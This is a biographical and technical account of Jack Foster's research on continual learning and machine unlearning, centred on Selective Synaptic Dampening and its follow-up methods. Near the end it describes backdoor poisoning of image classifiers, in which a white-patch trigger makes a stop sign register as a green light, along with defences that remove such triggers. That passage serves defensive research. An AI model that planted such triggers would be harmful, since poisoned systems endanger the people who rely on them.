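# Jack Foster: career and research in machine unlearning

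## From robotics to machine learning at Cambridge, 2020 to mid-2023

Jack Foster is a machine learning researcher who did his doctoral research at the University of Cambridge. He is best known for Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method he published in 2023 with Stefan Schoepf and Alexandra Brintrup. SSD is a form of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model, and it does this without retraining the neural network. Foster came to unlearning from agricultural robotics, and along the way he worked on continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones.

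### Education and doctoral project

Foster studied computer science at Keele University and then took a master's degree in robotics at the University of Birmingham. Before his doctorate, he also worked as a research assistant on nuclear robotics and on statistical simulations of human neuroimaging data, according to the Institute for Manufacturing, the part of Cambridge's engineering department he later joined. In 2020 he entered AgriFoRwArdS, a doctoral training centre in agri-food robotics that the University of Lincoln set up with Cambridge and the University of East Anglia. Its students spend a year at Lincoln on a master's in robotics and autonomous systems, then three years on a doctorate at one of the partner universities, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *AgriFoRwArdS Cohort 2*. This is why his Cambridge profiles list two master's degrees in robotics.

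His master's project at the centre already involved machine learning. AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Jack Foster* outlines a network that would predict rain from wind, humidity, temperature and air pressure, then keep learning from sensors on one small farm until its forecasts suited that farm. The forecast would be used with a soil moisture reading to decide whether to water the crop that day. Foster, Gudelis and Ghalamzan (2022) also briefly survey robot vision in *Robotic Perception in Agri-food Manipulation*, which dates from the Lincoln period. They repeatedly note that labelled pictures of crops are scarce and that the most accurate networks are often too large to run in real time on a machine in a field.

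Foster moved to Cambridge for his doctorate, with Brintrup as his supervisor and Dyson Farming as industrial partner. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the work through the training centre, and Dyson Farming and the James Dyson Foundation also supported it. From October 2023 he held a place on the Alan Turing Institute's enrichment scheme. According to AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *AgriFoRwArdS Alumni*, he completed the studentship in January 2025 and was then still working to submit his thesis.

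Brintrup, a professor of digital manufacturing, leads the Supply Chain AI Lab. Its researchers predict disruptions in supply networks, look for unrecorded dependencies between firms, and design software agents to take over routine decisions such as procurement, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Supply Chain AI Lab*. Foster's original thesis project, "Collaborative Lifelong Learning for Robust Site-Specific Crop Management", also had a good deal to do with agents, although a roboticist interested in farms was not an obvious fit for the lab. Soil and crops vary across a farm, so a farmer who treats it all alike gives each patch the average dose. Foster planned to place sensors around a farm, train networks to manage things like soil moisture patch by patch, and then have the machines learn from one another as well as from their own surroundings.

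He gave talks on collaborating agents in 2022 and presented a poster on them in September 2023, but the centre's list of his publications includes no paper on them. His papers were first on the "lifelong learning" half of the title and then on unlearning.

### What machine unlearning means

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an answer. Suppose a hospital wants to train a network to sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, using 10,000 photographs that have each been labelled by a doctor. Training starts with random parameters and goes through the photographs many times in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the answers less wrong. Once training ends, the hospital can run the network without the photographs.

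Now one patient asks the hospital to erase her 40 photographs. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to make such requests, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) names it as a frequent reason for unlearning. Deleting 40 rows from the hospital's database is easy, but it doesn't change the network's parameters, which the photographs helped set during training.

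The 40 photographs are the forget set, and the other 9,960 are the retain set. One sure remedy is to train a new network from scratch on the retain set alone. *SMI* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat this retrained model as the ideal, but retraining takes so much computing that they mostly use the model to judge methods that need less.

If the retrained model is the standard, the right accuracy on the forget set depends on what is being forgotten. The hospital's retrained network would probably still label most of the patient's 40 photographs correctly, since her moles look much like other people's. An unlearning method that makes the network get all 40 wrong has therefore gone too far and left its own trace in the network. But if the forget set is an entire category, such as every photograph of one disease, accuracy on it should fall to zero, because a network that was never trained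 on the disease cannot name it.

Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a trace remains, so researchers add a second test. Networks generally do better on their training data than on fresh data. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether a photograph was in the training set, based on how confident the network is about it. If unlearning has worked, the patient's photographs should be no easier for the attacker to pick out than a stranger's. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a score near 50 per cent means the attacker is doing no better than chance.

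A pass is more convincing when the attack is stronger. A simple attack checks only whether the network's error on an example falls below a threshold. A stronger one compares the network's confidence with that of several reference networks that were not trained on the example, which accounts for some photographs being easy for any network. Most fast unlearning methods have no formal guarantee, so a weak attack can make a poor method look good.

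The last idea needed here is a way to tell which parameters matter for which data. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix, or rather its diagonal, which holds one number per parameter. For a parameter $\theta_i$ and a set of $N$ photographs, the formula in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) comes to

$$F_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial\ln p_n}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

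Here $p_n$ is the probability that the network gives to the label of photograph $n$. The derivative measures how much the logarithm of that probability changes when the parameter changes slightly. Squaring the derivatives keeps positive and negative values from cancelling when they are averaged over the whole set. This average is the parameter's Fisher importance for that set.

A parameter can score very differently on two sets of data. Suppose parameter A responds to the outline of a mole and parameter B to a tattoo that appears only in the patient's photographs. Over her 40 photographs, both might score 4. Over all 10,000, A still scores 4, because everyone's moles have outlines, while B scores 4 × 40/10,000, or 0.016. Changing B would therefore affect almost no one but her, whereas changing A would harm the network for every patient.

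In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) justify the measure using the second derivative of the error. Near the end of training, this derivative shows how sharply the error rises if a parameter moves from its best value, which is a reasonable definition of "importance". Computing it directly takes a lot of computation, but the Fisher diagonal estimates the same quantity from first derivatives, which training produces anyway. However, the diagonal leaves out how parameters act together. Including those interactions would require one entry for every pair of parameters, or a hundred trillion entries for a network with ten million parameters.

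### Continual learning and BAdam

Unlearning is hard because training data have a lasting effect on a network. Continual learning has the opposite problem, which is that new training can erase what the network learned before. If the hospital trains its finished network further on photographs of burns alone, each adjustment improves its answers on burns, but nothing keeps the parameters it used for moles from changing. Its performance on moles can collapse, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This matters for robots because they have to handle new things as they work. Foster and Brintrup give the example of a warehouse packing robot that keeps encountering new products.

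One cure is to store old examples and mix them into later training. Another, which needs no store, is to make some parameters harder to move than others. The best-known method of this second kind is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

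Each parameter behaves as if a spring were pulling it back towards its old value $\theta_i^{*}$, and the spring is stiffer where the Fisher importance $F_i$ for the old task is higher. The constant $\lambda$ scales the stiffness of all the springs.

Methods that restrict parameter changes in this way are called "prior-based". In 2023, they suited robots because they were lightweight and stored no data, but on some basic tests they forgot as badly as a network with no protection against forgetting. Many also required information about when one task ended and the next began. Bayesian Gradient Descent did not, and Foster and Brintrup (2023) tried to improve on it in *Towards Robust Continual Learning with Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization* with their own version, BAdam.

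In both methods each parameter is a bell curve instead of a single number, with a mean $\mu$ (the current best guess) and a spread $\sigma$ (the uncertainty about it). Bayesian Gradient Descent updates the mean by

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2\,h_t$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $h_t$ is the gradient (the slope of the error on the current data as the parameter changes), averaged over random draws from the bell curves. This is ordinary training with one change, the factor $\sigma^2$. A parameter with a small spread takes small steps, so whatever it contributes to an old task is fairly safe.

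The spread has its own rule. Writing $g$ for the average of the gradient times the random draw $\epsilon$,

$$\sigma_t=\sigma_{t-1}\sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{t-1}g\right)^2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{t-1}^2\,g$$

For small spreads, $g$ is roughly the curvature of the error multiplied by $\sigma$. Where the error curves upwards, as it does around a good solution, $g$ is positive and the spread shrinks. If $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma g$ is 0.5, one update shrinks the spread to about 62 per cent of its old size; if it is −0.5, the spread grows to about 162 per cent. A parameter therefore becomes harder to change as it settles, and the method needs no signal that a task has ended.

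The weakness is speed. Bayesian Gradient Descent converges slowly, and a parameter that has not settled when the next task arrives is still loose. BAdam keeps the rule for the spread and replaces the rule for the mean with one taken from Adam, a standard training algorithm:

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma^2\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\gamma}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging the gradients smooths the path, and dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives each parameter its own step size. Foster and Brintrup expected the means to reach good values sooner, so that the spreads would shrink before new data arrived. They also thought it might help that Adam, normally to its disadvantage, seemed from earlier evidence to leave networks less changeable than plain gradient descent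 does. When they plotted the average size of the means during training, Bayesian Gradient Descent showed a sudden drop at each new task, as if the network were being partly reset. BAdam's drops were proportionally much smaller.

The main tests were Split MNIST and Split FashionMNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the split version presents them in pairs over five tasks, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. At the end the network must recognise all ten digits without being told which pair a digit came from. Split FashionMNIST does the same with pictures of clothing. The tests compared BAdam with Bayesian Gradient Descent, elastic weight consolidation and three other prior-based methods, and each result was an average over 15 runs from different random starts.

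Foster and Brintrup report that BAdam reached an accuracy of 0.41 on Split MNIST, against about 0.20 for the other methods, and 0.31 on Split FashionMNIST, against about 0.21. A network that classified the last pair of digits perfectly but had forgotten the other four pairs would score 0.20 on Split MNIST, so the older methods had in effect retained nothing from the earlier pairs. BAdam retained something, but it still got well over half of the digits wrong, on a dataset that an ordinary network learns easily when it is trained on all the digits together. Foster and Brintrup therefore claim only that BAdam was the best of the prior-based methods. Methods that store old examples still did better on such problems.

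BAdam became public on 15 September 2023, a few weeks after the SSD paper, but the work is older. Foster had given Dyson Farming a talk with almost the same title in May 2022. The first version of the paper opens with a sentence about "robotic agents" that must adapt to changing environments. By the July 2024 revision, that sentence is about "machine learning models".

BAdam protects parameters based on their spread and does not use Fisher importance. The technical link to unlearning is elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods Foster and Brintrup tested BAdam against. Elastic weight consolidation computes Fisher importance on an old task and limits changes to the important parameters. SSD computes Fisher importance on both the forget set and the full training data, then weakens the parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. In the hospital's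 network, it would shrink B, the tattoo parameter, and leave A alone. Foster and colleagues cite Kirkpatrick and colleagues for the use of Fisher information as a measure of importance. Foster does not say in the paper whether this link led him to change subject.

### Two papers on supply chains

Foster also did research closer to his lab's usual work. Food labels do not reliably show what is in food. Palm oil appeared under more than 200 names in the product data that Foster and Brintrup bought for *Aiding food security and sustainability efforts* (2023), and a label that lists peanut butter may not mention the palm oil inside it. They took about 3,000 products from American retailers, hid one ingredient at a time, and trained a graph neural network (a network that works on items and the links between them) to predict whether the hidden ingredient was present. They linked products of the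 same brand.

The network was right 87 per cent of the time on brands it had not been trained on, averaged over milk, egg, wheat, soy and palm oil. An ordinary network without the graph reached 85.5 per cent, so the links added little to the information in the ingredient lists. A second network identified substitutes of the same type and similar price without the unwanted ingredient, with just over 80 per cent accuracy. These results come from a single dataset, and the researchers recommend that human experts check the output before anyone acts on it. The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2023.

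Schoepf, who was also in Brintrup's lab, began the other paper. A manufacturer with a quality problem may suspect its suppliers, but suppliers do not share data about their machines. In *Identifying contributors to supply chain outcomes in a multi-echelon setting*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2023) proposed a way to estimate each supplier's influence on quality without seeing that data. The manufacturer sends each supplier the quality scores of the finished parts. Each supplier trains ten small networks to predict those scores from its own private data, and returns one number, the networks' total uncertainty. A supplier whose data predict the scores well probably has a large influence on them. The manufacturer also trains networks on pure noise to provide a baseline for no influence.

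No real supply chain had published the data needed for a test, so they used records from a production line in Detroit and treated each stage as a separate company. For comparison, they pooled all the data and applied SHAP, a standard technique for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. The two rankings agreed, with the same company at the top, although three lower-ranked companies were too close to separate with confidence. The method has an acknowledged gap in that it does not account for correlations between different companies' measurements, so a supplier might look influential only because its data track another company's.

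Schoepf and his co-authors had submitted the manuscript in early June 2023 and made it public in July. In August the same three people released Selective Synaptic Dampening.

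## Selective Synaptic Dampening, August 2023 to February 2024

In August 2023, two kinds of shortcut existed for making a trained network forget, and neither suited an organisation that wanted to delete its data. Most methods trained the network further, partly on the retain set, to repair the damage from forgetting. They worked well but required the organisation to keep the training data permanently. The others did no further training, but they were slow and badly damaged the network. Foster and colleagues designed Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) to forget without further training and still compete with the methods that relied on it. The paper marks Foster and Schoepf as equal contributors.

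### The methods SSD had to beat

In the paper's timings, Bad Teacher was the fastest of the methods that retrain. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed it in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023). It trains a copy of the original network to match the outputs of a network with random parameters, the bad teacher, on the forget set, and the outputs of the original on a sample of the retain set. The comparison also includes two cruder methods. Amnesiac unlearning gives each forget-set picture a random wrong label and continues training. UNSIR generates noise that maximises the network's error on the unwanted class, trains the network on that noise, and then repairs it with retained data.

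SSD's closest relative is Fisher Forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) introduced in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. It adds random noise to the parameters:

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+c\,F_i^{-1/4}\,n_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the parameter's Fisher importance for the retain set, $n_i$ is a random draw from a bell curve, and $c$ sets the overall amount of noise. Every parameter receives some noise, including those the network needs, but those that matter least to the retained data receive the most. The fourth root reduces the differences, so a parameter 10,000 times less important receives only ten times as much noise.

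In Golatkar and colleagues' own tests, removing one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) raised its error on the retained training pictures only from zero to 2.6 per cent. But they used a small network that they had first trained on similar pictures, and their method assumes that networks trained with and without the forget set end up with similar weights. When Foster and colleagues ran the method on a larger network with a hundred classes, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 1.18 per cent, about the same as guessing.

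### How SSD works

The simplest way to forget with Fisher importance would be to set every parameter with any importance for the forget set to zero. Nearly all parameters have some, though, so this would wreck the network. SSD changes only the parameters that matter disproportionately to the forget set:

1. Compute each parameter's importance over all the training data, $F_{D,i}$, and store it. This happens once, and the owner can then delete the training data.
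2. When a request arrives, compute each parameter's importance over the forget set, $F_{f,i}$.
3. Select a parameter if $F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{D,i}$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the user chooses.
4. Multiply each selected parameter by $\beta_i$ and leave the rest alone, where

$$\beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly SSD shrinks what it selects. The cap of 1 ensures that no parameter grows.

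Most of the paper's experiments on the smaller of its two networks use $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$. With these settings, a parameter with the value 0.80 might have an importance of 0.02 over all the data and 0.5 over the forget set. Its forget-set importance is 25 times as large, which is above the threshold of 10, so SSD multiplies the parameter by $\beta = 0.02/0.5 = 0.04$, shrinking it to 0.032. If its forget-set importance were 0.1, the ratio would be only 5 and SSD would leave the parameter at 0.80.

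These steps follow the paper's equation. The paper's printed pseudocode instead takes the smaller of the shrunken and original parameters, which would wrongly leave negative parameters unchanged. For example, if −0.80 shrinks to −0.032, the smaller of the two is still −0.80.

Foster and colleagues present the multiplication as a graded alternative to setting parameters to zero, with moderately specialised parameters shrinking moderately, but their settings allow little moderate shrinkage. SSD selects a parameter only if $F_{D,i}/F_{f,i}$ is below $1/\alpha$, so $\beta$ for a selected parameter is always below $\lambda/\alpha$. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, every selected parameter shrinks to less than a tenth of its size, while one that narrowly misses selection is unchanged. For face recognition they used $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$, which leaves less than 0.2 per cent of a selected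 parameter and is very nearly the same as setting it to zero.

Strictly speaking, step 3 should compare the forget set with the retain set. But the retain set changes with every request, so the owner would have to keep the data and recompute its importances each time. When the forget set is small, comparing it with the full training set gives almost the same answer. The stored importances go out of date as requests accumulate, but Foster and colleagues expected this to happen slowly, and thought the only harm would be that SSD protected some parameters it had already shrunk.

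### Tests on image classifiers

Foster and his coauthors tested SSD on ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, and on a Vision Transformer with 85 million. Some tests removed a whole class, others a subclass (rockets from a broader class of vehicles), and others 100 random pictures. They used a simple membership inference attack from Chundawat and colleagues. Its score is the share of forget-set pictures that it classifies as training data, and the target is the retrained model's score.

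The table gives the results for removing the rocket class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. "Further training" means five more passes over the retain set.

| | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.27 | 80.90 | 93.40 | 111 |
| Retrained model | 72.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1,805 |
| SSD | 74.54 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 120 |
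| Bad Teacher | 74.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 120 |
| UNSIR | 73.89 | 28.66 | 1.94 | 138 |
| Amnesiac | 73.34 | 0.00 | 29.56 | 147 |
| Further training | 64.05 | 0.00 | 13.70 | 159 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28,744 |

SSD changed only 1.7 per cent of the parameters and ended near the retrained model on every measure. The times make it look slower than it is because they include loading the network and measuring the results, which took 111 seconds even for the untouched model. SSD itself took about nine seconds, against roughly 28 minutes for retraining and nearly eight hours for Fisher Forgetting. Step 1 takes up most of those nine seconds, so a later request should take only a second or two. Bad Teacher was just as fast on a first request, so SSD's advantage over it is not needing stored pictures.

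Foster and colleagues searched for good values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ on only two classes, one of which was rocket. The same settings worked well for three other CIFAR-100 classes, but removing "baby" cut retain accuracy from 76.38 to 44.05 per cent. Doubling $\alpha$ to 20 raised it to 72.98, almost exactly the retrained model's figure. With the Vision Transformer, SSD sometimes removed too little. After SSD was used to remove "lamp", the network still recognised 37 per cent of the lamps, whereas a retrained model recognised none.

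The face recognition test is closer to a real privacy request. Foster and colleagues removed five celebrities, one at a time, from a network trained on 105. On average, accuracy fell from 97.84 per cent to zero on the removed person, and from 98.52 to 98.42 per cent on everyone else. Each celebrity was a separate class, though, which is easier to remove than a person whose pictures are spread across classes shared with others.

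Subclasses are harder to forget correctly because a retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images is no longer zero. A ResNet18 retrained without pictures of the sea still put 91 per cent of them in the correct broad class, natural scenes, and the attack classified 52 per cent of them as training data. With SSD instead of retraining, these figures were 75 and 22 per cent, so SSD had removed too much. On the Vision Transformer it removed too little, as attack success fell only from 88 to 82 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the retrained model.

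Random pictures are the nearest match to the hospital's patient, but the results for them show very little. On ResNet18 the attack scored 75.78 per cent against the original model, 74.22 against the retrained one and 72.65 after SSD. Foster and colleagues describe SSD's performance on random pictures as similar to retraining, which is true, but the original model's score was just as close to the retrained one. The attack is also a poor measure for this case, because it classified nearly three quarters of the pictures as training data in the retrained model, which had never trained on them.

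### Does only specialised information threaten privacy?

SSD is designed to preserve general knowledge. Foster and colleagues start from earlier findings that large networks memorise individual training examples and that parameters in later layers specialise in particular features. They reason that a parameter that matters as much to the retained data as to the forget set probably encodes something general, such as the shape of a person. Knowing what people look like violates nobody's privacy, but being able to recognise a particular person, such as Jane Smith, might, and they expect that ability to depend on specialised parameters.

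The first half of this argument is sound. Golatkar and colleagues had already defined forgetting in a similar way, as removing only what an attacker could not have inferred from the retained data. For example, anyone can guess that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes, so that fact need not be removed. Golatkar and colleagues also offer some evidence about where specialised information is stored. They trained two networks from the same random start, one without any handwritten 5s. Some of the small pattern detectors differed between the networks, while others that had nothing to do with 5s were identical.

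The weak step in this argument is assuming that specialised information is stored in specialised parameters. A private fact can be specific to one person and still depend on parameters that the network uses for everyone. Those parameters would have similar importance for the forget set and for the training data, so SSD would not dampen them. *PrivUn* (2026) tested how much personal information an attacker could recover from language models after unlearning. As the forget set grew, recovery changed in much the same way for the targeted records and for associated records outside the forget set, which the study attributes to shared representations. The links between records did not follow obvious relationships such as social networks. The study used language models and unlearning methods other than SSD, so it does not show that SSD fails on images, but it does make it unsafe to assume that one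 person's data has its own parameters.

Unlearning that succeeds technically may still not satisfy the law. In *Position* (2025), Marino, Kurmanji and Lane warn of sometimes sizeable gaps between what unlearning can do and what AI regulation might use it for.

### Can a network forget too much?

Foster and colleagues judge success by closeness to the retrained model because, in their view, forgetting too thoroughly can itself leak information. They took the argument from Chundawat and colleagues, who give the example of removing Boeings from a network trained on Boeings and other aircraft. A network that had never trained on Boeings would still classify most of them as aeroplanes. If the network instead consistently classifies them as mushrooms, it must still be able to distinguish Boeings from other aircraft, and an attacker who notices the pattern can tell what someone tried to erase. Researchers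 call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Golatkar and colleagues had seen a similar effect in practice. When they trained a network on random labels for the forget set, its confidence on those images clustered around chance. Neither the original nor the retrained model did this, so the images stood out more than they would have without any unlearning.

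On this standard, an attack score of zero can be a bad sign. In the test with pictures of the sea, Bad Teacher brought the ResNet18 score down to 0.00 and Amnesiac brought it down to 4.45, far below the retrained model's 52. Foster and colleagues suggest that both methods may be subject to the Streisand effect. The clearest example is Bad Teacher, Chundawat and colleagues' own method. *RULER* (2026) later tested a simplified version of Bad Teacher on tabular data, and it passed every check on the network's outputs. But when the forget set was 1 per cent of the data, the network's internal representations of the forgotten records lay further from those of the retained records than under any of four other fast methods. This is evidence that the method leaves an unusual trace, but not that an attack can exploit it.

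By the same standard, SSD did poorly in a test reported only in the paper's appendix. The test is almost exactly the Boeing example: Foster and colleagues made a ResNet18 forget babies, who were part of its broader class of people. The retrained model still recognised 80 per cent of the babies as people, but after SSD the model recognised only 9 per cent. Bad Teacher came much closer on accuracy, at 75 per cent. Foster and colleagues found SSD the closest to retraining on average, but they conceded that the field had not settled what a good attack score is, which makes any ranking uncertain.

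### Limits that Foster and colleagues admit

Like the other methods in the comparison, SSD has no formal guarantee, which is a serious weakness for a legal request. The owner must also choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Foster and colleagues note that their choices stayed within one order of magnitude across two very different networks, with $\alpha$ from 5 to 50 and $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. SSD can still fail badly within that range, as it did on the baby class. Detecting such a failure requires measuring accuracy, so an owner who has deleted the training set still needs a test set. Foster and colleagues suggest that future work might set $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ automatically from the network's errors on the forget set.

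Each request shrinks more parameters, and SSD has no repair step to restore performance. After enough requests, the network's accuracy on the retained data will therefore decline, and badly chosen settings make this happen sooner. The paper does not measure how many requests this takes.

Large forget sets are another open problem. Foster and colleagues note that experiments typically remove no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the data, and they leave larger subsets to future work. If importance is an average over single examples, as defined earlier, SSD's selection rule also limits how large the forget set can be. When the forget set is a tenth of the training data, a parameter's importance over all the data is at least a tenth of its importance over the forget set, so with $\alpha$ at 10, SSD would select no parameters.

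### The Turing Institute and Vancouver

Foster began his placement at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, two months after SSD came out. He went through a competitive enrichment scheme that offered doctoral students six or nine months there, according to STAI CDT's *Anna Gausen and Madeleine Waller accepted on to Turing Enrichment Scheme 2023* (2023). By then his thesis project had a new title, "Overcoming Spatio-Temporal Variance in Deep Knowledge Graph Reasoning Tasks", and its main example was the food supply chain, where trading patterns keep changing. In the University of Cambridge's *Jack Foster accepted into the Turing Enrichment Scheme*, he explains that models in such a setting need to "forget outdated information" as well as learn new things without losing old ones. This connects unlearning to his original research on continual learning and gives a reason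 for it other than privacy.

In *Jack reflects on the Turing Enrichment Scheme*, written after nine months of the placement, Foster describes working a couple of days a week from the institute's offices at the British Library, with a mentor, travel funding and no obligations. About 50 other doctoral students joined at the same time. He saw the scheme mainly as "a tool for networking", though he chose to keep his own network there fairly small. He most valued the range of expertise, from machine learning theory to health and government.

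In February 2024 Foster travelled to Vancouver for AAAI-24, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had accepted the SSD paper as a poster. The presentation took place on 23 February, and the paper appeared in the proceedings a month later. Foster told AgriFoRwArdS CDT, in *Jack travels to Canada for AAAI-24* (2024), that the best part was finding out how relevant the research was. He had not expected to meet people in industry working on similar topics, and he felt that meeting them "added some extra credibility to our work".

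## Unlearning with less data and less tuning, 2024 to 2025

SSD required labels for the forget set, good values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, a complete list of what to forget, and access to the full training data at least once. In 2024, Foster and Schoepf released four papers, all co-authored with Brintrup, that each removed one of these requirements.

The author order roughly indicates who did what. The paper on labels marks Foster and Schoepf as equal contributors, as the SSD paper did. Schoepf led the papers on settings and on incomplete forget sets, both of which improve SSD. Foster led the fourth, which replaces SSD's approach with a method that needs no retained data. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists four papers by Foster up to 2025. He is first author on two of them, the SSD paper and the one on unlearning without retained data.

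### Forgetting without labels

Fisher importance depends on the network's error, so computing it requires the right answer for every example. An owner may not have those answers. A company might want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted pictures as a precaution, without knowing how they were labelled or even whether they were in the training data. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) replaced Fisher importance with a measure that Aljundi and colleagues had proposed for continual learning in 2018:

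$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the list of numbers that the network outputs for example $k$, and $\lVert f(x_k)\rVert$ is its length as a vector. A parameter counts as important if a small change to it has a large effect on the squared length, whether or not the answer gets better. Using the length takes less computation because it needs one gradient per example instead of one for each output. The rest of SSD stays the same, including the single pass over the training data, which no longer needs labels.

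The new measure worked about as well as the old one. After removing the rocket class from the CIFAR-100 ResNet18, loss-free SSD had a retain accuracy of 75.67 per cent, against 74.54 for SSD, and neither network recognised any rockets. Loss-free SSD also removed the lamp class completely from the Vision Transformer, which SSD had not done. But the user still had to choose $\alpha$. In the rocket test, values from 5 to 25 worked well, while a value of 1 cut retain accuracy to 17 per cent and a value of 50 left the network recognising 72 per cent of the rockets.

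### Automatic settings

$\alpha$ is hard to set because the values that work well change from one request to the next. In *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) found that values from about 10 to 80 worked when rockets were their own class. When the same pictures were part of a broader class of vehicles, the range was 5 to 25.

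Adaptive SSD fixes $\lambda$ at 1, because a search on the rocket class showed that it hardly mattered unless it was zero. It then chooses $\alpha$ indirectly, by deciding what share of the parameters to shrink. For each parameter it divides the importance for the forget set by the importance for all the training data, and it sets $\alpha$ at the $p$-th percentile of these ratios, where

$$p=100-\log\left(1+100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

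and $|D_f|/|D|$ is the forget set's share of the training data. (The paper prints the ratio of importances upside down, which would not select the parameters that its text describes.) With a natural logarithm, a forget set of 1 per cent gives $p=99.31$, so adaptive SSD shrinks the 0.69 per cent of parameters with the highest ratios. A forget set of 10 per cent raises this to 2.4 per cent. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar examples share the parameters that memorise them, so that ten times as much data needs far fewer than ten times as many changes. Schoepf and colleagues thought a general guarantee was out of reach and relied on experiments instead.

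The formula fixes two weaknesses of the original SSD. It always selects some parameters to shrink, whereas the original could select none when the forget set was large. It also left retain accuracy at 76.10 per cent after removing the "baby" class from ResNet18, a task on which SSD's fixed settings had failed badly.

Adaptive SSD did less well at forgetting subclasses. After it removed the pictures of the sea, ResNet18 put only 34 per cent of them in the right broad class, compared with 75 after SSD and 91 for the retrained model. When the Vision Transformer had to forget babies within the class of people, its accuracy on them fell to 41 per cent after adaptive SSD, compared with 94 after SSD and 93 for the retrained model. The paper describes the sea results as stronger unlearning, but they are worse if the retrained model is the standard. A likely reason is that the formula uses only the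 size of the forget set, so it selects the same share of parameters whether or not similar pictures remain in the training data.

The paper's main application is in supply chains, the lab's usual field. Staff often type records into spreadsheets by hand, and they make mistakes. By the time someone finds the errors, the correct labels may be lost, so the owner can at best remove the errors' influence on the model. Schoepf and his co-authors trained small networks on an online retailer's delivery records to predict whether an order would be early, on time or late. They deliberately mislabelled between 0.25 and 10 per cent of the training records, a hundred times at each level, and tested the networks on later orders.

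With 5 per cent of labels wrong, adaptive SSD raised the accuracy of the middle-sized network from 86.70 to 87.42 per cent. Retraining without the errors gave 86.69, and one more round of training on the clean records gave 86.68. The largest gain in any test was 0.92 percentage points. The method became unreliable when more than 5 per cent of labels were wrong. At 10 per cent, it cut the largest network's accuracy from 86.56 to 82.53 per cent.

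These gains are hard to interpret because the wrong labels did not seem to harm the networks. The middle-sized network was slightly more accurate when trained with 10 per cent of its labels wrong (86.92) than with 0.25 per cent wrong (86.34). Removing the harm done by wrong labels therefore can't fully explain the gains. Schoepf and his co-authors suggest that some wrong labels may make a network more robust, but they did not test this.

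### Undiscovered poison

After an attack on the training data, a model's owner may not find all the poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker adds a small white patch to some training pictures and labels them all as the same class. The trained network will then put almost any picture with the patch in that class. In a car, a trigger like this could make a stop sign register as a green light. If the owner finds only some of the poisoned pictures and retrains on everything else, the remaining ones will create the same trigger again.

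*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) used a benchmark for this problem on which SSD was the only earlier method with any real success. Methods that train on the retained data relearn the trigger from the poisoned samples still hidden in it. SSD does no training, and those samples have little effect on the parameter importances it averages over the whole training set. But SSD lowered the networks' accuracy by 5.68 percentage points on average, and sometimes by as much as 20.

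Part of the damage came from badly chosen settings. These are usually chosen by balancing forgetting against accuracy on the retained data, but here those data include undetected poisoned pictures with false labels. Once the trigger is gone, the network classifies these pictures correctly, but its answers no longer match the false labels, so successful unlearning is measured as a loss of accuracy.

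The paper's search, Poison Trigger Neutralisation, avoids this by using only the poisoned pictures that the owner has found. It shrinks a small share of the parameters, chosen with adaptive SSD's percentile formula, then checks how often the network still gives those pictures their false label. If the rate is above a fifth of its original level, the search repeats with a slightly larger share, stopping once the rate falls below that threshold. Each attempt is quick because it reuses the same parameter importances.

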